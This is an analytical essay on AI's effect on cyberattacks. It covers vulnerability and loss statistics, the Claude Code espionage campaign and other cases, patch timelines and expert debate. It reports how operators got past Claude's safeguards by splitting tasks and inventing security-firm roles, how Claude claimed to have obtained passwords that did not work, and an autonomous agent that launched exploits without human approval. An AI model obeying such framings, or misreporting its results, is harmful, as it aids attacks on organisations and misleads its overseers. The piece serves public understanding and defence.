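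Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, shows 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026. By design, it doesn't divide that number by the number of CVEs. The CVE Program has let more organisations issue entries, so CVEs would have multiplied even if programmers had made no more mistakes and nobody had searched harder. The share of CVEs that VulnCheck counts as exploited fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. Exploited flaws increased over that time but CVEs increased faster, so the lower share doesn't mean that software became twice as safe.

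Both firms only know about attacks that someone noticed. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days of 2025, a historic low. They suggest that browsers may have become harder to attack, or that attackers may have become better at hiding. Many routers and firewalls can't run the software that companies use to detect break-ins, so attacks on them are also easy to miss.

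CVE counts miss some flaws because a cloud company can fix its own service without requesting a CVE. Markovic reports that such companies often do this with flaws found by AI. CVE entries also have no standard label for AI discovery.

Neither firm's count shows whether an attacker used AI, which is the largest gap in the data. The 1.3% figure covers flaws that AI found, usually for a defender. If a criminal has a chatbot write an exploit for a flaw that a human found, both firms record it as an ordinary attack.

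### Attackers caught using AI

Better evidence comes from cases where someone saw the attacker's tools or conversations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

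MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, says the operators tried to get around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks and inventing roles for themselves, such as working for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in its summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

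That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much the group needed it. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also made things up, including claims to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A capable state could have attacked 30 organisations without AI, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves a spy agency staff time than that it lets the agency break into systems it couldn't before.

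The zero-day exploit that Google disclosed in May 2026 is stronger evidence about exploit writing. The original account, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that the exploit bypassed the second login step of a popular open-source system administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists signs that a language model wrote it, including textbook formatting, detailed help text and a made-up severity score, which a human attacker would have little reason to include.

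These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a criminal could find a flaw himself and then ask a chatbot to write the code. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. The criminals made mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit.

State hackers have used Google's Gemini for similar research. The Next Web reports that a Chinese-linked group looking for flaws in router software told Gemini to act as a "senior security auditor". A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google could see this because it could read the prompts, which it can't do when a group uses a downloaded model.

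### An attack with nobody directing it

In early September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully automatic system against real targets, but by November it had. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a program on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. The program connected several AI models and repeatedly compared popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified the likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and launched it without human approval.

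The server also contained data from victims, many of them apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the files were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a country. One comment was an instruction to put the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a chatbot's advice to its user, so AI may have helped to build the system too.

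*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that another comment called the system a "pilot". The same server held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, so the automatic exploits may not have produced all of the stolen data. Even so, the case shows that somebody outside a laboratory has built a system that turns patches into attacks and has used it on real organisations.

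Other attackers automate parts of a break-in with free tools that security testers wrote for legitimate work. On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals and others had been using one of them, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, governments and energy companies since at least August. Google saw an intruder use another, CAIRN, against a US aerospace organisation. These tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change their approach when an attempt fails.

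For now the tools also "trade stealth for velocity", in Google's words, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. That would be a problem for a spy who wants to stay inside a ministry's network for two years, but it might not matter to a thief who needs twenty minutes. Google expects the tools to become quieter as the models improve.

After the PaperCut flaws became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. In one, they gained full administrator control of the network within minutes. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic for attacks, believes the attackers used language models to write their exploits. But attackers had used these flaws before the patch, so a working exploit existed without that help.

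### Four days to install a patch

BeyondTrust sells software that lets a company's technical staff control its computers remotely. An AI agent built by the firm Hacktron found a flaw in the software that let anyone who could reach the server run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of its disclosure in early 2026, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victims' computers.

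Defenders used AI in this case, and there is no public evidence that the attackers did. Four days is also not especially fast by older standards, since CISA was already warning in 2021 that many attacks began on the day of disclosure. But the case shows how AI can add to the danger even if only honest people use it, because each time they publish a flaw, organisations have to install the fix before attackers exploit it. An organisation that took 43 days, the median for a full fix in Verizon's figures, would have been exposed for 39 days after the first attack.

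Leaving the flaw alone wouldn't have been safe either, because someone else might have found it, and duplicate discoveries seem to be more common now. AI can find flaws faster than companies can install fixes.

Suppose a company uses software affected by 2% of all new CVEs, and each fix takes an hour to test and install. It would have had about 100 hours of work in January 2026 and about 215 in August, which is more than one person's full-time job. At Google's rate of one exploited flaw in 431, attackers would exploit about one of those flaws every two months. The company would have to do hundreds of hours of work to stop that one attack, because it couldn't know beforehand which flaw it would be.

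CISA's three-day rule covers only flaws that attackers already use, which makes this more manageable if the evidence of attacks is reliable. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them, but defenders still had to find out which ones worked.

Software makers will also have less time to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero normally gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. A shorter deadline leaves less time for someone else to find the same flaw, but also for the maker to check that the fix works.

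### Following the money

Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, an average of about 40% a year. Nearly all of that growth came before AI could do much serious hacking. If losses grew by another 40% in a year, AI might have caused some of the increase, but the old trend would be enough to explain it.

The totals are also a poor measure of exploits. Investment scams accounted for about $6.6 billion in 2024, and a scammer who persuades someone to send money doesn't need a software flaw. Language models may well help scammers persuade people, but that is a different kind of AI risk. Ransomware losses look small in the same report, at about $12 million, because the figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and many victims don't tell the FBI what they lost.

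A single theft can be as large as a whole category of crime. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The haul equals more than a third of all losses reported to the FBI for 2024, and is about four times the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. North Korean hackers had already used a fake job offer in 2022 to get into the company behind the online game Axie Infinity, from which they stole more than $600 million. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed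 no AI.

If he is right, AI is part of the explanation for the theft, because Binance had given an AI tool enough access to make it worth hijacking, but the $6.3 billion shouldn't be counted as harm from AI hackers. The hackers might have found another way in without the tool, and nobody outside the investigation can say how much harder that would have been.

Other attackers have also begun to target AI tools. Google has tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software since January 2025, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Such programs often hold keys to a company's other systems. VulnCheck watched attackers break into Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and collect credentials that were probably for OpenAI and Claude accounts. But so far, only 28 of the 495 exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded, about 6%, were in AI products, while a third were in the software that runs ordinary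 websites.

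## Why do experts disagree about what AI changes?

Security experts can look at the same figures on real attacks and reach opposite conclusions about AI. Some disagree about facts. Others are thinking about different years or victims, so they could all be right.

### Attackers already had enough flaws

Elze (2026), writing for the security firm TrustedSec in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, accepts that Claude Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws and helping to build exploits, but doubts that this is the main problem for most companies. "Infinite bugs were never the issue," he writes. Ransomware gangs get in with stolen passwords, phishing emails and flaws that have had a fix for months, then move around easily because few companies separate one part of the network from another. A gang that can do this has little need for a new exploit.

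In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues that if cheaper tools automatically caused more attacks, free chatbots and cloned voices should already have caused a large increase in fraud. He has seen some such fraud, but far less than people predicted. Using a new exploit on a real company also takes more skill than writing fake emails with a chatbot.

One of Saxe's readers replied that the flood has arrived, since losses reported to the FBI reached $20.9 billion in 2025, about five times the 2020 figure. But losses grew by only 26% that year, more slowly than before, while the tools improved. Still, that increase was $4.3 billion, more than all the losses reported for 2020. AI could be responsible for a good deal of it without making the growth rate look unusual.

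Garrity also thinks AI's effect has been modest so far. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that the main AI projects for finding flaws started in April and May, so none ran for the whole half-year he studied. In July, Microsoft's monthly update fixed 622 flaws, three times the record set in June. Garrity himself says attackers often begin exploiting a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

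Elze's essay contains a good objection to his own view. He thinks defenders have relied on attackers being slow, and that faster exploit writing makes every late patch more dangerous. If most companies fail at the basics, tools that let attackers exploit those failures sooner should matter a lot to those companies.

He expects people to make such attacks unprofitable in the long run, as they did with an earlier kind of theft. For years, thieves hacked into large retailers and copied card numbers from the memory of the tills. Retailers stopped this mainly by adopting chip cards and better encryption, which left less worth copying, rather than by catching more intruders.

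### Victims who weren't worth the trouble

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) worry about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite UK figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Most such organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce, which is close to Manheim's idea of "secure by apathy".

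Murphy and Stone expect AI to end that scarcity and to make attackers harder to catch. Investigators identify hackers partly by their habits, such as reusing old code or working office hours in a particular time zone, but an AI agent can write new code at any hour. Being harder to catch matters only if fear of arrest holds attackers back. Murphy and Stone believe it does, while Florêncio and Herley treated the risk of arrest as negligible.

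Defensive AI may reach these organisations too late. In March 2017, for example, the US credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff began patching at once but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stayed for 76 days, stealing records on about 148 million Americans.

AI could have kept an accurate list of Equifax's software and spotted the missing application. But auditors had told the company years earlier to make such a list and automate its patching, and it hadn't done so. The case is weaker evidence about neglected targets, because the attackers were Chinese state hackers, who evidently thought Equifax was worth a skilled person's time.

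Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that AI lets people do things they don't understand. This began with "script kiddies", who broke into computers with tools that others had written. He thinks long training also teaches people the rules of a profession. Any doctor could poison someone, but very few do. Peter Williams, a trained professional, sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, but one exception doesn't refute Schneier's claim that such people are rare.

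A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because defences that stop one will stop them all. This may be true of a well-kept network, but not of a company that is safe only because nobody has tried to break in. A better objection is that thieves would still struggle to make money from a small firm with good backups and no embarrassing secrets.

### Fast attacks on old flaws

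Another argument is that new flaws get too much attention. Microsoft and Mozilla have dealt with them for over twenty years and could probably cope with ten times as many for a while. They can also use AI to search their code for flaws before releasing it. No comparable remedy exists for attacks on flaws that users haven't patched, for deception, or for intruders who make better use of the access they have.

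Even older models could help to exploit a published flaw. While building a test of AI hacking, either Murphy or Stone exploited several serious flaws within hours. He used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), the public descriptions of the flaws and the code's history. In September 2026, Schneier (2026) wrote that the time available to patch had shrunk to "immediately".

Deception now takes less work too. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 people, 54% clicked a link in emails that AI had researched and written on its own. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12% clicked in ordinary phishing emails. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an attacker can now tailor emails to each victim without spending time on them.

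AI may make the most difference after a break-in. Suppose an AI agent takes over a programmer's computer and uses the programmer's accounts to reach colleagues. If each victim leads to two more, there will be about 2,000 victims after ten rounds. If each leads to half a victim on average, the outbreak will end after about two victims in total. Defenders can therefore prevent a disaster without stopping every break-in, but they have to keep that average below one.

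Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that a company can slow down suspicious connections and require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. An intruder who wants to stay hidden may have to use a small model, while the company can run a large one on its own servers. Lohn also wants public funding for live patching, which updates a program without restarting it, because fear of downtime is one reason patches are late.

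In that paper, published in May, Lohn called layered defences promising against many intelligent attackers. By December he was less confident. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which he warns that such defences may break down against attackers who adapt and operate at scale.

The claim that software makers can cope with more new flaws is also doubtful outside the big companies. One volunteer may maintain a program that thousands of companies use, and most volunteers could not handle twenty serious reports a month.

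### Can defenders search first?

Schneier expects a dangerous few years but thinks defenders will win in the end. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox and then fixed them. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against an updated copy. Software makers can also search new code for flaws before anyone else sees it.

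A 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe helps to explain why things might get worse before they get better. As Murphy and Stone summarise it, extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them, p. The attacker is left with the flaws that the defender missed:

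100 × p × (1 − p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

If AI raises the share from 10% to 50%, the attacker has almost three times as many usable flaws, even though both sides have equally good AI. Defenders are better off than before only once the share passes 90%. The example is too favorable to defenders because it assumes that users install every fix at once and that nobody adds new code.

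Schneier acknowledges several uncertainties in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. AI might not learn to write secure code, and it might find flaws faster than it can produce reliable fixes. Attackers might also manipulate the defenders' AI, and some old cameras and industrial controllers may never get patches.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises the problem of cost. If a thorough AI search costs $1,000 per program, a bank with 10,000 programs would need $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could choose ten and spend $10,000. This is a serious problem for software that only the bank uses, but the maker of widely used software can pay for one search that protects every customer.

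The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first because attackers' work is easier to speed up. An attacker can hand most of a search for flaws to a model, but a company installing a fix still has to coordinate several teams and make sure the update doesn't break anything.

### Proving that code is correct

Defenders wouldn't have to find flaws before attackers do if they could prove there were none. In formal verification, programmers write an exact description of what a program must do, then a mathematical proof that the code always does it.

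The usual objection to proving software correct is cost. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of a small operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. For most software, the flaws cost less than a proof would, and users usually pay for the flaws.

Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs much cheaper. It doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense, because a small, reliable program checks every proof and rejects the bad ones. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) supports his prediction. It describes using AI agents to help verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a core of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof that nobody had to read.

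People still planned the work in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. Linux has about 40 million lines, roughly 6,000 times as many as xv6. The cost objection is now much weaker for small, critical programs, but it still holds for most of the software people use.

A proof also covers only what people thought to specify. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, the blogger kirancodes removed the proofs from a verified file-compression program so that Claude wouldn't know about them and give up its search for bugs early. The search, whose results Mason (2026) quotes, found no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million test runs, but it did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One let an attacker disable the program, and the other was in supporting software that the proofs assumed was correct. Ken Thompson warned in 1984 about trusting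 such software.

Lohn still wants governments to fund this work because even a very capable AI can't break the properties a sound proof guarantees, so defenders could concentrate on everything else. But a proof won't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, so many of the gangs Elze describes would still get in.

### The best-defended targets

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an article for the website Lawfare, argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective, and that automation helps attackers least against the best-defended targets. He thinks AI is much better at the detection defenders need than at the deception attackers need. Large organisations also have more data for their defensive AI to learn from.

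One of his examples is a small group that used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, another group had stolen more than 15 times as much without AI. This shows that AI wasn't necessary for a large theft, but the first group might have stolen nothing without it.

Some of Maschmeyer's evidence is out of date. He noted that XBOW's AI topped a ranking of bug hunters in 2025 mostly by finding simple flaws. In 2026, XBOW's team used AI to build a full Chrome exploit chain, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened Zero Energy network in every attempt. His argument about stealth has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra passed only about half of Irregular's evasion tests.

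Maschmeyer returned to the subject after the Hugging Face break-in, predicting in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that attackers will have an advantage only until defenders catch up in using AI. He argues that Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents quickly because the agents tried so many things in a few days. But they still got into its servers, and that access might be enough for a thief.

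### Facts, dates and victims

Better records could settle some of these disagreements:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Attackers already had enough flaws (Elze, Saxe) | More and more ransomware attacks begin with newly found flaws |
| Neglected organisations will suffer most (Murphy and Stone) | Attacks on them rise no faster than attacks on well-defended ones |
| AI attackers are easy to detect (Maschmeyer) | AI agents stay hidden in well-monitored networks for months |
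| Defenders can fix most findable flaws (Schneier) | Each better model finds as many flaws as the last, even in old code |

Other disagreements are mostly about timing. Elze describes how gangs broke into companies up to April 2026, while Schneier is thinking of a time when AI checks all new code, so both could be right. But the "short term" may last decades for a factory with a controller that nobody can patch.

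Experts cannot settle whose security matters most by studying records of attacks. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Lohn's work, concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders, because each side has many goals. If AI led to more stolen data but shorter hospital shutdowns, people could reasonably disagree about who had gained.

Suppose that 20 large companies a year lose $50 million each to attacks, and 2,000 small ones lose $100,000 each. AI then halves the number of large victims and doubles the number of small ones. Total losses fall from $1.2 billion to $900 million, but the number of victims rises from 2,020 to 4,010. An economist might call this an improvement because total losses fell, but the 2,000 additional small businesses that were attacked would disagree.

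Maschmeyer seems to disagree with Murphy and Stone about whether AI favours defenders, but all three expect small organisations with little money for security to suffer most. Maschmeyer also thinks AI will help authoritarian governments spy on their critics.

An organisation that neglects its security often doesn't pay for most of the harm. Equifax's settlement included at least $380 million for the people affected, or about $2.60 for each person whose records the hackers stole. A company that expects to pay so little has a weak reason to spend more on security before an attack. Murphy and Stone warn that if many companies wait until they have been attacked, they will all try to hire the same few security experts at once.
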